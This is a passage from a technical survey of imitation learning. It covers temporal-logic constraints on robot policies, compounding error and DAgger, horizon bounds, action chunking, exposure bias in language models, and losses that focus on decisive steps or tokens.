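The 100% in the last row is partly guaranteed, because the procedure added cuts until no run left the mode. But four cuts were enough at every noise level, and the arm still always reached its goal. The cloned network also stopped leaving the mode after cuts were added, but with large noise about a quarter of its runs never reached the attractor.

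Six people who didn't know how the system worked each disturbed the real arm in five trials of the soup task, and all 30 trials eventually succeeded. If the true success rate were 90%, all 30 would still succeed about 4% of the time, so the result suggests a high rate but can't establish a perfect one. The test was also somewhat lenient, because the arm only had to move at least one bead, it could try again after a spill, and some of the people chose to help it.

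The formula's contribution is clearer in another experiment, where the arm had to slide a cube along an inspection track and then drop it at a release station. Using a single stable motion learned from the demonstrations, the arm coped with small pushes, but after a large push it reached the release station without taking the cube along the track. With the formula and the learned cuts, the arm went back to the start of the track and tried again until the inspection was complete.

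### What the guarantee leaves out

Wang and colleagues prove that the robot's run satisfies its formula if every mode is convex, there are finitely many disturbances, and these disturbances lead only to modes that the demonstrations contain. They also assume that the sensors are perfect and that the formula describes the task.

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. An L-shaped region is not convex, and a flat cut that blocks an exit at its inner corner can also close off part of the L. The assumption about disturbances is easier to accept, because no robot can finish a job if someone never stops pushing it away.

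Perfect sensors are a strong requirement. On the real arm, the bead sensor was either a camera that detected red or a person watching and labeling in real time, and the other two sensors used hand-tuned distance thresholds. The definitions also allow a false "done" reading, which someone could produce by shaking the spoon empty and pushing it over the second bowl. Wang and colleagues treat a jump from reaching to done as physically impossible, but that holds only for the soup itself, since the three sensors could still register such a jump.

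The formula permits spills because it lets the robot go from transporting back to reaching. The guarantee is therefore only that the soup will eventually arrive, with no limit on how much spills first. The robot also learns where to put its cuts by failing. This is acceptable with beads, but not in tasks where one failure is final, such as those of Peng and colleagues in which the robot must not drop anything.

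A cloned policy can break the required order even when nobody touches the robot. Wang and colleagues' cloned network succeeded in only 88.9% of undisturbed runs that started exactly at demonstrated positions, and the rest failed through the network's own errors. This result conflicts with their remark that every behavior-cloning method should succeed without disturbances because the policy never leaves the situations in its training data. Their theorem still holds, because it covers only the stable motions.

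### Adding the formula to the loss

A simpler idea is to keep ordinary imitation and penalize violations of the formula during training. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, minimize

$$\mathcal L_{\text{imitation}}+\eta\,\mathcal L_{\text{formula}},$$

where $\eta$ sets how much the formula counts. For an "always" condition, the formula loss is the worst violation at any step of the run, and for an "eventually" condition it is the smallest. Because it doesn't average over steps, one bad moment can't disappear among 99 good ones. (The actual loss uses smoothed versions of the maximum and minimum, so that an optimizer can follow its slope.)

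If the formula loss is zero and the smoothing is negligible, the motion satisfies the formula for that input, but training doesn't necessarily bring the loss to zero. In tests with two-dimensional curves, adding the formula reduced the loss for avoiding an obstacle from 0.0695 to 0.0003, but the loss for obeying a speed limit only from 0.0098 to 0.0090. When the system had to avoid obstacles in 20 situations it hadn't trained on, the average loss fell from 0.0605 to 0.0272, and to 0.0192 when training included a search for the inputs most likely to break the condition. These are averages, and Innes and Ramamoorthy don't report how many motions met the condition.

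They also had a two-armed robot pour rubber ducks from a cup into a container. The human demonstrator tended to tip the cup too early, so they added a formula for "Don't tip the cup until you are close to the container". The robot delayed the final tip, as expected, but it also moved the cup toward the container sooner. This ended the ban on tipping earlier and let the rest of the motion stay closer to the demonstration. That works well for pouring ducks, but in another task it could mean swinging a full cup past something fragile.

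### Practicing with an automaton

*Imitation Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fan and Zhu, 2025) uses the formula to guide *reinforcement learning*, in which a policy improves by trial and reward. Many of the tasks, such as driving around a track, never end. Fan and Zhu prove that two policies' chances of satisfying a formula differ by at most twice the total variation distance between their runs, which is a looser version of the bound derived earlier. They point out that this bound doesn't apply directly in practice, because the demonstrations would have to be infinitely long. In the tasks that repeat, their demonstrations complete at most two cycles.

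One known method trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to distinguish the expert's situations from the learner's, and rewards the learner for situations that look like the expert's. This can backfire when the task's steps must happen in order. Early in training, the learner rarely gets near the end of a cycle, so situations there look especially expert-like. The learner can then collect high rewards by staying near the end without ever finishing.

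Fan and Zhu therefore split every run wherever the automaton registers a completed cycle and treat each piece as a separate attempt. Completing a cycle has the highest possible value, so it is better than hovering. They also train a separate discriminator for each stage and scale the rewards so that any situation in a later stage earns more than any in an earlier one.

With five demonstrations, the method completed three to four laps of a simulated driving track in 500 steps, while the competing methods struggled to complete one. It couldn't solve the task without dividing the runs. The separate discriminators helped in most tasks, but a policy can still meet the condition for one step in a way that makes the next step impossible. They didn't help with a simulated two-legged runner that had to do repeated front flips. Runs in which it barely stood on its back legs counted as successes for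 that stage, and the learner sometimes imitated them and then lacked the momentum for the next flip.

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Fan and Zhu don't guarantee that the trained policy satisfies the formula. Estimating the probability of satisfying a formula forever is intractable, so their scores instead count completed visits to the automaton's goal states, with later visits worth less.

### Learning the conditions from demonstrations

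All these methods need someone to write the formula, though Wang and colleagues show that software can generate much of their formula from a single successful run by listing which mode followed which. But a run in which the cook adds chicken and then broccoli doesn't show whether that order matters. More demonstrations help only if the cook adds the broccoli first in some of them.

*Differentiable SpaTiaL* (2026) generates many candidate conditions for a pick-and-place task with three obstacles, such as staying above a certain box during one phase. It discards every candidate that any of the 30 demonstrations violates. For each phase and obstacle, it keeps the two candidates that the demonstrations satisfy most comfortably, then finds the widest safety margins that hold in all 30. A habit shared by all 30 demonstrations would pass this test as easily as a requirement.

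Examples of failure can help separate the two. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) get them from the learner's own attempts. A search algorithm proposes a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that the learner's earlier attempts break as often as possible. The learner then looks for the most rewarding behavior that obeys this formula, and its new attempts are used in the next search. If it finds a shortcut that the expert never took, the formula may be missing a condition. The method requires knowing the task's reward in advance. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) also learn a formula together with a controller in *Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control*.

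In one of Cho and colleagues' tests, the true condition was to visit a red, a green and a blue region in that order. From 20 demonstrations, the algorithm learned a similar-looking formula built from two nested "untils". Of 1,000 runs that all satisfied the learned formula, 18.5% broke the true one. This may be partly because the learned formula's distance limits for red and blue were 0.001 too generous, so a run could stop just short of a region. The formula also doesn't require the robot to visit green or blue if it starts in red, because "until red" is then already satisfied.

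A policy can also fail to follow a good formula. Cho and colleagues taught a gripper to keep a peg in contact with a hole while inserting it, using holes tilted by up to 10 degrees. In simulation with holes tilted by 45 or 90 degrees, 63.3% of the runs broke the true condition, mostly by small amounts. They partly blame their training method, which weighs violations of the formula against reward. The competing methods did worse, with violation rates above 85.9% in all but one of the comparisons on unfamiliar settings.

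A network can also learn the modes. On their project page, Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 sequel, *Grounding Language Plans in Demonstrations through Counterfactual Perturbations*, which slightly alters a few demonstrations to produce many more runs, some of which fail. The network learns to predict which runs succeed, and in doing so learns where one mode ends and the next begins. Like the checker in Hanneke and colleagues' example, the failed runs provide information about failure that correct demonstrations don't contain.

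### Steering a policy that is already trained

Several projects from 2026 add formulas to the large generative policies that now control many robot arms. In *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026) tested a policy that picks up a can and drops it into a box, and it succeeded in all 50 runs. When they added the condition that the can must always stay within 5 degrees of upright, the same policy violated it in 84% of runs. The original task didn't include this condition, so the violations aren't evidence that the policy copied its demonstrations badly.

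They corrected the behavior without retraining the policy, a diffusion policy that produces actions by refining random numbers in stages. At each stage, a separately trained network predicts where the proposed actions would take the can. The algorithm then computes the formula's *robustness*, a number that is positive if the condition holds and grows with the safety margin, and adjusts the actions slightly to increase it. Violations fell to 4% of runs, and the robot still delivered every can. Generating several action sequences and keeping the one with the best robustness barely helped, with violations in 82% of runs.

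Other projects use the formula at a different point. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) gives it to the policy as input in place of a written instruction, but this doesn't force the policy to obey it. *STeP* (2026) keeps the formula outside the learned network and checks it throughout the run. In its simulated tests, SmolVLA, a policy that takes instructions in ordinary language, often broke extra requirements about space and timing. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) is closest to the soup robot. It learns short behaviors from labeled demonstrations, and an automaton strings them together while the robot runs, so no demonstration has to show the whole sequence.

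If a user gives the task in ordinary language, software has to translate it into a formula. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a planner that builds its plan directly from such a translation. Whether the plan is correct depends on the formula, on how its terms are matched to objects in the room, and on the planner's model of what the robot's actions do. If the formula puts the steps in the wrong order, a plan that follows it exactly would still pass every check against it.

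Order is also harder to enforce by nudging than uprightness. The algorithm can use the next few predicted positions to check whether a can will stay upright, but whether the spoon has already been in the soup may depend on what happened a minute ago. Zoellner and colleagues say that most existing methods of this kind are limited in handling long-range conditions, and they see supporting such conditions as the most significant next step for their own method. They propose predicting the automaton's next state instead of the next physical state, but haven't yet built such a system.

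## How do small deviations grow when the learner acts on its own?

In the soup experiments, people pushed the arm into situations that the demonstrations didn't contain. A policy can also get into such situations through its own small errors. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes this with a policy that learned to steer a car in a video game from a person's driving. The person mostly kept to the middle of the road, so most of the training images show the middle of the road. Sooner or later the policy steers a little differently and the car drifts off center. The next image is slightly unlike the training images, so the next error is likely to be larger. It takes the car nearer the edge, where the policy has almost no examples to go by, and often the car then leaves the road. Researchers call this *compounding error*. (Some robots fail before they can drift at all, like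 Cowling's arm that never left its rest position.)

Bagnell rules out two simpler explanations. A linear formula was enough to drive the course, so the task wasn't too hard for the policy. The policy also hadn't memorized its examples, since its errors on held-out images were close to those on the training images.

The driving results come from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). The track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. The cloned policy fell three or four times per lap. Training on more expert laps didn't help, because the laps were nearly identical and rarely showed how to get back from the edge. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so no demonstration showed what to do right next to one.

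### A cost that grows with the square of the horizon

Suppose that each step of a run costs between 0 and 1, and write $J$ for the expected total cost. As before, $\varepsilon$ is the policy's average rate of disagreement with the expert over the steps of the expert's runs. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

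The probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at least once is at most $T\varepsilon$, and the cost of a run in which it does is at most $T$. Multiplying these bounds gives the two factors of $T$.

Three states are enough to reach this bound. A car starts at a junction. The correct turn leads to a road, where steps cost nothing, and the wrong turn leads into a ditch, where every step costs 1. Reversing gets the car out at once, but the expert never takes the wrong turn, so no demonstration includes reversing out of the ditch. Suppose each run has 100 steps. The cloned policy takes the wrong turn in 10% of runs, never reverses, and makes no mistakes on the road. The junction is one step in 100, so the policy's average disagreement with the expert is 0.1%. But one run in ten costs 100, so the expected cost is 10, which equals $T^2\varepsilon$. If each mistake cost only a single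 step, the expected cost would be 0.1.

With the same average disagreement over 200 steps, the policy would take the wrong turn in 20% of runs and incur a cost of 200 each time. Doubling the length would therefore quadruple the expected cost, to 40. If the cost depends only on whether the run passes at the end, a failed run costs 1 regardless of length, and the bound reduces to the $T\varepsilon$ derived earlier.

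### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

If the demonstrations lack the ditch, the obvious remedy is to demonstrate the ditch. It's hard to guess in advance which situations a policy will get into, though, so Ross and colleagues let the policy find them. Their method, *DAgger* (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's runs.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
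3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these situations. The policy stays in control, so the expert's answers go into the training data and not to the motors.
4. Train a new policy on all the data so far, and go back to step 2.

In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. The Mario policy learned to get unstuck because the expert now labeled the positions where the policy was stuck.

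Whether this helps depends on *recoverability*. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of a run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that a policy which disagrees with the expert at a rate $\varepsilon'$ in *its own* situations has

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+uT\varepsilon'.$$

In the junction example, $u$ is 1 because the expert would reverse out of the ditch, so the bound now grows only in proportion to $T$. If the ditch had no way out, $u$ would be 100 and the bound would be as bad as before.

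DAgger guarantees a small $\varepsilon'$ only if some available policy can fit all the situations it collects. Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the trained policies does about as well on the situations it encounters as the best available policy does on all the situations collected.

When a task is judged only as a success or failure, $u$ is the most that one wrong action can raise the chance of failure. If the robot drops a glass, even an expert cannot save the run, so $u$ is 1 and the bound is $T\varepsilon'$, the same form as for plain cloning. DAgger therefore improves the guarantee against drift, which an expert can correct, but not against a mistake that permanently violates a task condition.

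Labels also can't make up for information that the policy doesn't receive. Bagnell reports that DAgger taught a flying robot to get through dense forest almost as well as a human pilot. Most of its remaining crashes happened when it dodged a tree, lost sight of that tree, and then flew sideways into it while avoiding the next one. Like the soup arm, the robot had no record of what happened earlier.

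### When a longer task doesn't mean a larger loss

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound makes long tasks look hopeless if $\varepsilon$ stays the same as $T$ grows. Foster and colleagues show that it need not stay the same, because a longer demonstration also contains more training examples. They compare whole runs by the *squared Hellinger distance*,

$$D_H^2(P_E,P_\pi)=\sum_{\tau}\left(\sqrt{P_E(\tau)}-\sqrt{P_\pi(\tau)}\right)^2,$$

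which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have no run in common.

As in the earlier guarantee for maximum likelihood, suppose that one of the learner's $|\Pi|$ candidate policies is the expert's. After $n$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy that maximum likelihood picks satisfies

$$D_H^2(P_E,P_\pi)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Because logarithmic losses add up over a run, the learner is in effect choosing among distributions over whole runs. It needs enough runs to tell the candidates apart, and that number doesn't depend on how many steps each run has. In the junction example, a policy that takes the wrong turn 10% of the time gives 100 correct demonstrations a probability of $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. The expert's policy gives them a probability of 1, so it fits the demonstrations far better.

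The consequence for a single success-or-failure reward is simple. Sorting runs into successes and failures can't increase the Hellinger distance, so the failure rates $f_E$ and $f_\pi$ satisfy

$$\sqrt{f_\pi}\le\sqrt{f_E}+D_H.$$

If the expert never fails, the policy's failure rate is at most $D_H^2$, for any horizon and any task conditions. With $D_H^2=0.01$, that limit is 1%. If the expert fails in 4% of runs, the policy can fail in up to 9% at the same distance.

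When reward comes at every step and the expert is deterministic, the shortfall is at most $T\times D_H^2$. This bound grows linearly with the horizon rather than quadratically, and only because a longer run has more reward to lose. The older bound is still correct, but under these conditions the average disagreement per step shrinks roughly as $1/(nT)$, which cancels one of the older bound's two factors of $T$.

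Foster and colleagues' horizon-free bound requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step. If it has separate parameters for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ is $T$ times as large and the bound depends on the horizon again. The candidate policies must also include the expert, and in the two games they almost certainly didn't. The Mario expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future, while the learner received a coarse grid of cells around Mario. The kart policy was a linear formula, which was good enough to drive well but unlikely to reproduce a person's steering exactly. The failure of plain cloning in those games therefore doesn't contradict the bound.

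### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The kart is also outside their result because steering is continuous. The argument needs the learner to agree with the expert exactly most of the time, which, as explained earlier, a learner can't do when actions are real numbers. It can only get close, and Simchowitz and colleagues prove that being close can be of little use even under conditions that look benign:

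- The expert is deterministic and smooth, so its action changes gradually as the state changes.
- The system is stable. The effect of a nudge fades exponentially, both when nobody is steering and when the expert is.
- The learner has only the demonstrations and doesn't know the system's equations.
- The learned policy is "simple": it is smooth, it uses only the current state, and any randomness in it is the same in every state.

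They construct tasks of this kind in which the cost of the learner's errors when it acts on its own is larger than its error on the expert's states by a factor proportional to $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling. The value of $1.05^T$ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The result holds for every method that learns only from demonstrations, even one that is given the task's cost function.

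The proof centers on two systems whose demonstrations look the same. Each system has two coordinates, and the demonstrations show how the expert corrects an error in the second coordinate but not how it corrects one in the first. Both systems settle down if left alone. In one, settling down depends on an interaction between the coordinates, and copying the demonstrated corrections cancels that interaction. How an error in the first coordinate then evolves depends on the learner's response to it, a number $a$ that the learner has to guess.

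In one version, each step multiplies the error by $1.2+a$ in the first system and by $a-0.95$ in the second. Choosing $a=-1.2$ removes the error immediately in the first system but more than doubles it at every step in the second. The best compromise is $a=-0.125$, which makes the error grow by 7.5% per step in both. After 100 steps, an error of 0.01 mm grows to about 14 mm. The expert avoids this because it responds correctly to the system it is in. The learner could also stay safe by doing nothing, but then it wouldn't be imitating the expert.

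Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a task built on this idea. During a single training run, the cloned policy's validation loss fell while its performance in rollouts got worse. Random commands worked better than any learned policy because the system settles by itself.

Several things can prevent the exponential growth. A learner that knows the system's equations can reject policies that would destabilize it. Demonstrations can also help if they spread out around the expert's usual path, for instance because of random noise in the commands. If the expert keeps the system steady and the data are spread widely enough, plain cloning works, and the factor between the two errors grows only in proportion to $T$. Policies that aren't simple can also escape this particular construction, for example by committing to several actions at a time or by using randomness that varies with the state, but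 this doesn't prove that they work in every stable system. If the system is unstable when nobody steers it, the factor can be as large as $2^T$, and in a system with enough dimensions no policy of any kind avoids this without further information.

These mathematically constructed worst cases show that stability, a smooth expert and a small action error aren't enough to guarantee good performance. Ordinary robot arms may not behave this way.

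### Why predicting several actions at once helps

Most recent robot policies use *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a sequence of, say, 20 actions from one observation and executes some or all of them before observing again. This improves results, which is a little surprising because the policy ignores newer observations while it acts. The usual explanations are that chunks reproduce the rhythm of human movement, that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound, and that predicting further ahead makes the network learn more useful features.

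Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues tested these explanations by running trained policies in different ways (*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, 2026). A *delayed* policy computes a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. In the "random delay" version, the observation's age varies randomly from step to step. The table gives percentage success rates for some of their simulated tasks, with the best chunk length or delay for each.

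| Tasks | Newest observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 household tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A delayed policy, which acts on an older observation, makes as many decisions as one that uses the newest observation, yet it did better than chunking on Libero-90. Making fewer decisions therefore can't be the main reason chunking works there. Lazzati and colleagues argue that the robot had drifted less at the time of the older observation, so that observation looks more like the demonstrations. They prove that in smooth deterministic systems, delay and chunking share an upper bound on compounding errors, which grows far more slowly than the worst case for a policy that uses the newest observation.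 For 100 steps and a delay of ten, the bound still allows errors to grow by a factor of billions, so it helps explain the direction of the effect but not its size. They also note that when each command sets the arm's position directly, errors grow only quadratically.

Human hesitation is another part of the explanation. In one task, a person moves the gripper to a drawer handle, pauses for several steps, and then pulls. The images barely change during the pause, so the newest image alone doesn't show how long the pause has lasted. A policy that uses only that image splits its prediction between waiting and pulling. An observation from before the pause shows how many steps remain until the pull. But across the 90 tasks, the amount of hesitation hardly predicted how much chunking helped.

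Neither effect explains Tool Hang, where a fixed delay recovered only about half of the benefit. Lazzati and colleagues point out that chunking uses observations of different ages, from new ones for the first action to old ones for the last. It therefore works somewhat like an *ensemble*, a group of predictors whose separate errors partly cancel. Random delays also vary the age of the observations, and they brought success on Tool Hang close to the level of chunking. On a real robot arm, with three tasks and 50 rollouts per method, random delays matched or beat chunking. Using several separately trained networks raised success on the Transport task from 12.6% to 41.5%.

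These results apply to robots that receive about 15 to 20 commands per second. At 50 to 60 commands per second, delayed policies no longer matched chunking, perhaps because people don't change their movements that often, so a chunk captures one continuous motion. Delays and chunks also slow the robot's reactions, so if an object slips, the robot may go on acting for a while as if it hadn't.

### Language models that continue their own text

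A language model learns from the expert's text during training, but in use it continues text it has written itself. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. *SOAR* (2026) traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Bengio and colleagues, who partly corrected for the mismatch by sometimes replacing the expert's tokens with the model's during training.

A 2006 calculation by Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues quote, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each symbol in a string of zeros and ones should repeat the one before it, and a model gets this wrong 1% of the time. If the model is given the correct preceding symbols, it makes an average of one mistake per 100 symbols. If it continues from its own output, every symbol after a mistake is wrong until another mistake reverses it, and about 29 symbols in a 100-symbol string are wrong on average.

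Slips matter less in ordinary prose, because most of them don't determine everything that follows. Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters there. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) cites work linking exposure bias to invented content in machine translation, and other work questioning how large it is in open-ended writing.

Measuring it means separating the effect of the model's own text from its ordinary prediction errors. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a measure called *excess accumulated error* for a small "student" model that learns from a larger "teacher". Let $R(l)$ be the student's total divergence from the teacher over $l$ tokens when the student wrote the preceding text, and $\epsilon(l)$ its average divergence per token when the teacher wrote it. The measure is

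$$\frac{R(l)-l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)}\times100\%,$$

which is zero if the student does no worse on its own text. It measures agreement with the teacher and not correctness, so a student could score well by continuing a mistake just as the teacher would.

*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a student model that handles images and text, using 1,000 held-out answers of more than 100 tokens. The gap between the total error on the model's own text and on the reference text widened as answers got longer. This shows that the model does worse on its own text, but not that the extra error per token grows, since a constant extra error per token would also widen the gap.

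*MemDLM* (2026) examines a language model that fills in masked words over several rounds. By the end of generation, its loss was substantially higher when it had filled in the earlier words itself than when they came from the reference answer. Some of this increase may be harmless, since a correct answer that differs from the reference also has a high loss.

The evidence on recovery is mixed. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), three models gave answers that built on a wrong fact they had stated early on. The models didn't correct themselves in any of the 111 original answers. Replacing the wrong fact with the true one reduced the share of answers with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%. These results are consistent with strong exposure bias, but replacing the fact with a different false one helped about as much, and the models knew the correct fact in only 2 of the 111 cases when asked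 separately. Only one error met the study's test for a model that knew better and went wrong because of its own earlier words. Most of the others seem to come from ignorance, which better training on the model's own text wouldn't fix.

A model can also appear to recover from an error when it hasn't. *When Noise Lowers The Loss* (2026) inserted noise into pieces of music and measured how well music-generating models predicted what came next. The loss rose briefly and then fell again, because the models quickly adapted to the corrupted notes and relied on them. A low loss later in the sequence is therefore weak evidence that the model has recovered.

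As with robots, one remedy is to train on the learner's own mistakes. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies DAgger to a system that answers a question by finding several documents in turn. Each document becomes part of the next search, so a wrong one affects every later step. The training data already list the documents needed for each question, so a program can label the system's mistakes by looking up which documents are still missing, whatever the system has retrieved so far.

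## Why can a low average error hide a failure at the decisive step?

Training on the learner's own mistakes changes which situations go into the loss, but the loss is still an average over steps. Most steps barely affect the outcome of a task, so a policy can have a low average error and still do badly at the few steps that determine it.

Suppose a robot takes 200 steps to move a bottle, and the grasp takes up ten of them. During the other 190, many paths are acceptable. As Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Critical Interval MSE*, the gripper can carry the bottle sideways or lift it higher first. The expert took one such path, so a policy that takes another gets a large error. Say one policy has a squared error of 4 at each of the 190 steps and 1 at each step of the grasp, while a second policy has 3 and 9. The first averages 3.85 and the second 3.3, so the second looks better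 even though its error during the grasp is nine times as large. Harmless differences in route can therefore hide a failure, as the accurate approach did in the peg example.

In text, most tokens are easy to predict. If a model gives 199 tokens of an answer a probability of 0.99 and the decisive one 0.1, its average loss is 0.022, compared with 0.010 if it had also given the decisive token 0.99. Giving a harmless synonym a low probability can raise the loss just as much.

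Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, a position paper, that easy, frequent tokens also use up most of the training signal before the model learns the rare ones that decide whether an answer is right. This can't be true throughout training, because once the model gives a token a probability close to 1, the loss on that token changes the model very little. Easy tokens can still dominate early in training, or because there are so many of them.

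### Marking the decisive intervals

Huang and colleagues compute the action error only in *critical intervals*, the parts of a demonstration where accuracy strongly affects the outcome. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, marks these intervals in the video. It receives no examples from the task, and a fresh copy handles each demonstration. The model first processes the whole video, then examines frames 0.1 to 0.25 seconds apart around each possible interval boundary.

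Its instructions are the same for every task. It marks deliberate contact with an object, from about 5 cm away until contact. It marks fine positioning near a target, from about 10 cm away until the object is in place. It also marks visibly risky handling, such as when the object is fragile or close to an obstacle. It leaves out long free movements, waiting and the return to rest. If the expert tried the same thing several times, it marks only the last attempt.

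The next problem is timing. A policy that closes the gripper one step after the expert did may grasp just as well, but a step-by-step comparison counts the delay as an error. Huang and colleagues therefore use *dynamic time warping*, which matches each predicted action to an expert action at nearly the same time, without changing their order. Write $\hat a_p$ for the policy's predicted action at position $p$ of a chunk and $a_q$ for the expert's at position $q$. The error at a critical step is

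$$\ell=\min_{P}\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p,q)\in P}\left\|\hat a_p-a_q\right\|^2,\qquad |p-q|\le w,$$

where $P$ is a list of matched pairs. In the simulated tests $w$ was 1, so the match could shift by only one step. A policy that predicts chunks also makes several predictions for the same moment, each from a different observation. The robot averages these when it runs, so the evaluation averages them too.

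The score, CI-MSE, is the median of these errors over all critical steps, and the ordinary error that Huang and colleagues compare it with is the median over all steps. Even huge errors may not affect a median if they occur in fewer than half of the steps, so the results don't show directly how a true average would have done.

### Tests on 27 simulated policies

The simulated tests used 49 household tasks with about 10,000 demonstrations. Huang and colleagues compared 27 trained policies that differed in design, size, training time or amount of data. Each policy attempted 12 of the tasks 20 times. The *rank correlation* between error and success compares the policies' order by error with their order by success. It is −1 if lower error always goes with higher success, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

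The rank correlation was −0.87 for CI-MSE and −0.61 for ordinary error. The policy with the lowest ordinary error succeeded in 10.8% of its trials, while the one with the lowest CI-MSE succeeded in 53.3%, the highest rate of any policy.

The sharpest contrast came from five policies that differed only in how much of the training data they saw. The table lists them from most to least successful, with their places when ordered from lowest to highest error:

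| Share of data | Success rate | Place by ordinary error | Place by CI-MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.0% | 4th | 1st |
| 100% | 18.8% | 5th | 4th |
| 40% | 17.9% | 3rd | 2nd |
| 60% | 17.5% | 2nd | 3rd |
| 20% | 10.8% | 1st | 5th |

Here ordinary error ranked the policies almost exactly backwards, with a correlation of +0.90 with success rate, while CI-MSE had −0.70. Both figures depend heavily on the policy trained on 20% of the data, which was clearly the worst but had the lowest ordinary error and the highest CI-MSE. With 240 trials each, the success rates of the other four policies are too close to rank reliably.

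Huang and colleagues tested whether CI-MSE might work merely because it picks out small actions, since robots move slowly near objects. Their baseline corrects the error for the size of the actions. It did slightly better than ordinary error overall, but it ranked the five policies above just as badly, at +0.90.

CI-MSE was not always better than ordinary error. Among five policies that differed in the size of their *action head*, the part of the network that produces the movements, its linear correlation with success was weaker (−0.60 against −0.75) and its rank correlation was the same (−0.70). CI-MSE did identify the best of the five, but its scores for the top two were almost identical (2.891 and 2.893), even though their success rates were 28.7% and 22.5%.

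Marking the intervals strengthened the rank correlation more than adjusting for timing did. Adding only the intervals to ordinary error moved the correlation from −0.61 to −0.78, while adding only time warping moved it to −0.68.

The advantage was less consistent when the test conditions differed from the training data:

| Rank correlation with success | Ordinary error | Size-corrected error | CI-MSE |
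|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in new positions | −0.77 | −0.86 | −0.88 |
| New backgrounds and table textures | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.66 |
| New tasks | −0.36 | −0.67 | −0.69 |

On new tasks, the policy with the lowest CI-MSE was 12 percentage points worse than the best one, while choosing by size-corrected error gave the best one. Many policies almost never succeeded on the new tasks or with the new backgrounds, so they are hard to rank by any measure.

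### Four tasks on a real arm

Huang and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on pouring water, placing a computer mouse on its pad, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. For each task they compared four policies trained on different amounts of data, once with unfamiliar objects and once in unfamiliar surroundings. They rated the policies with the Elo system used in chess, based on which policy did better in pairs of trials.

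CI-MSE ranked the policies better than ordinary error did in five of the eight comparisons, equally well in two and worse in one. It identified the best policy in four comparisons, while ordinary error did so in two. Each comparison included only four policies, so swapping two in the ranking changes the correlation considerably.

The weakest results came mostly from the towel and the charger. For those tasks, different people had recorded the held-out demonstrations and the training data, so a policy could get a high error for not moving like the new person, even inside a critical interval. For the charger in unfamiliar surroundings, both measures had a correlation of +0.40 with performance, so lower error tended to go with worse performance.

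### Which tokens decide an answer?

In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) find the decisive tokens in text by replacing them one at a time. They first let a model solve a problem by always choosing its most probable token, and keep the solution only if the final answer is right. At each position, they then replace the token with the model's second choice and let the model continue from there, and do the same with its third choice. They call the original token *critical* if both continuations end in a wrong answer.

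For example, suppose a box holds 12 pencils, and Mia buys 3 boxes and gives away 5 pencils. The model writes: "Mia has 3 × 12 = 36 pencils. After giving away 5, she has 36 − 5 = 31." The test might then go like this:

| Token | Second and third choices | Final answers | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| has | buys, gets | 31, 31 | no |
| 3 (before ×) | 12, 5 | 31, 55 | no |
| 36 (after =) | 35, 32 | 30, 27 | yes |
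| After | Then, She | 31, 31 | no |
| − | +, × | 41, 180 | yes |

The first number isn't critical, because 12 × 3 is as good as 3 × 12, but some replacements, such as 5, would still ruin the answer.

Across five models, 6.7% to 11.6% of tokens were critical. Most were numbers, which made up over 80% of the critical tokens for one model and over 50% for another. *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (2026) finds that 5% to 11% of tokens in programs are critical, but it defines critical tokens differently, by prediction errors, uncertainty and influence on later text.

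Ruan and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the critical tokens only. With $c_t=1$ for a critical token and 0 for any other, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{\sum_t c_t\log \pi(y_t\mid \text{question},y_{<t})}{\sum_t c_t},$$

where the sums run over all solutions. The other tokens stay in the text as context but don't affect the loss. Average accuracy on 11 mathematics tests, in percent, was:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | All tokens | Critical tokens |
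|---|---|---|---|
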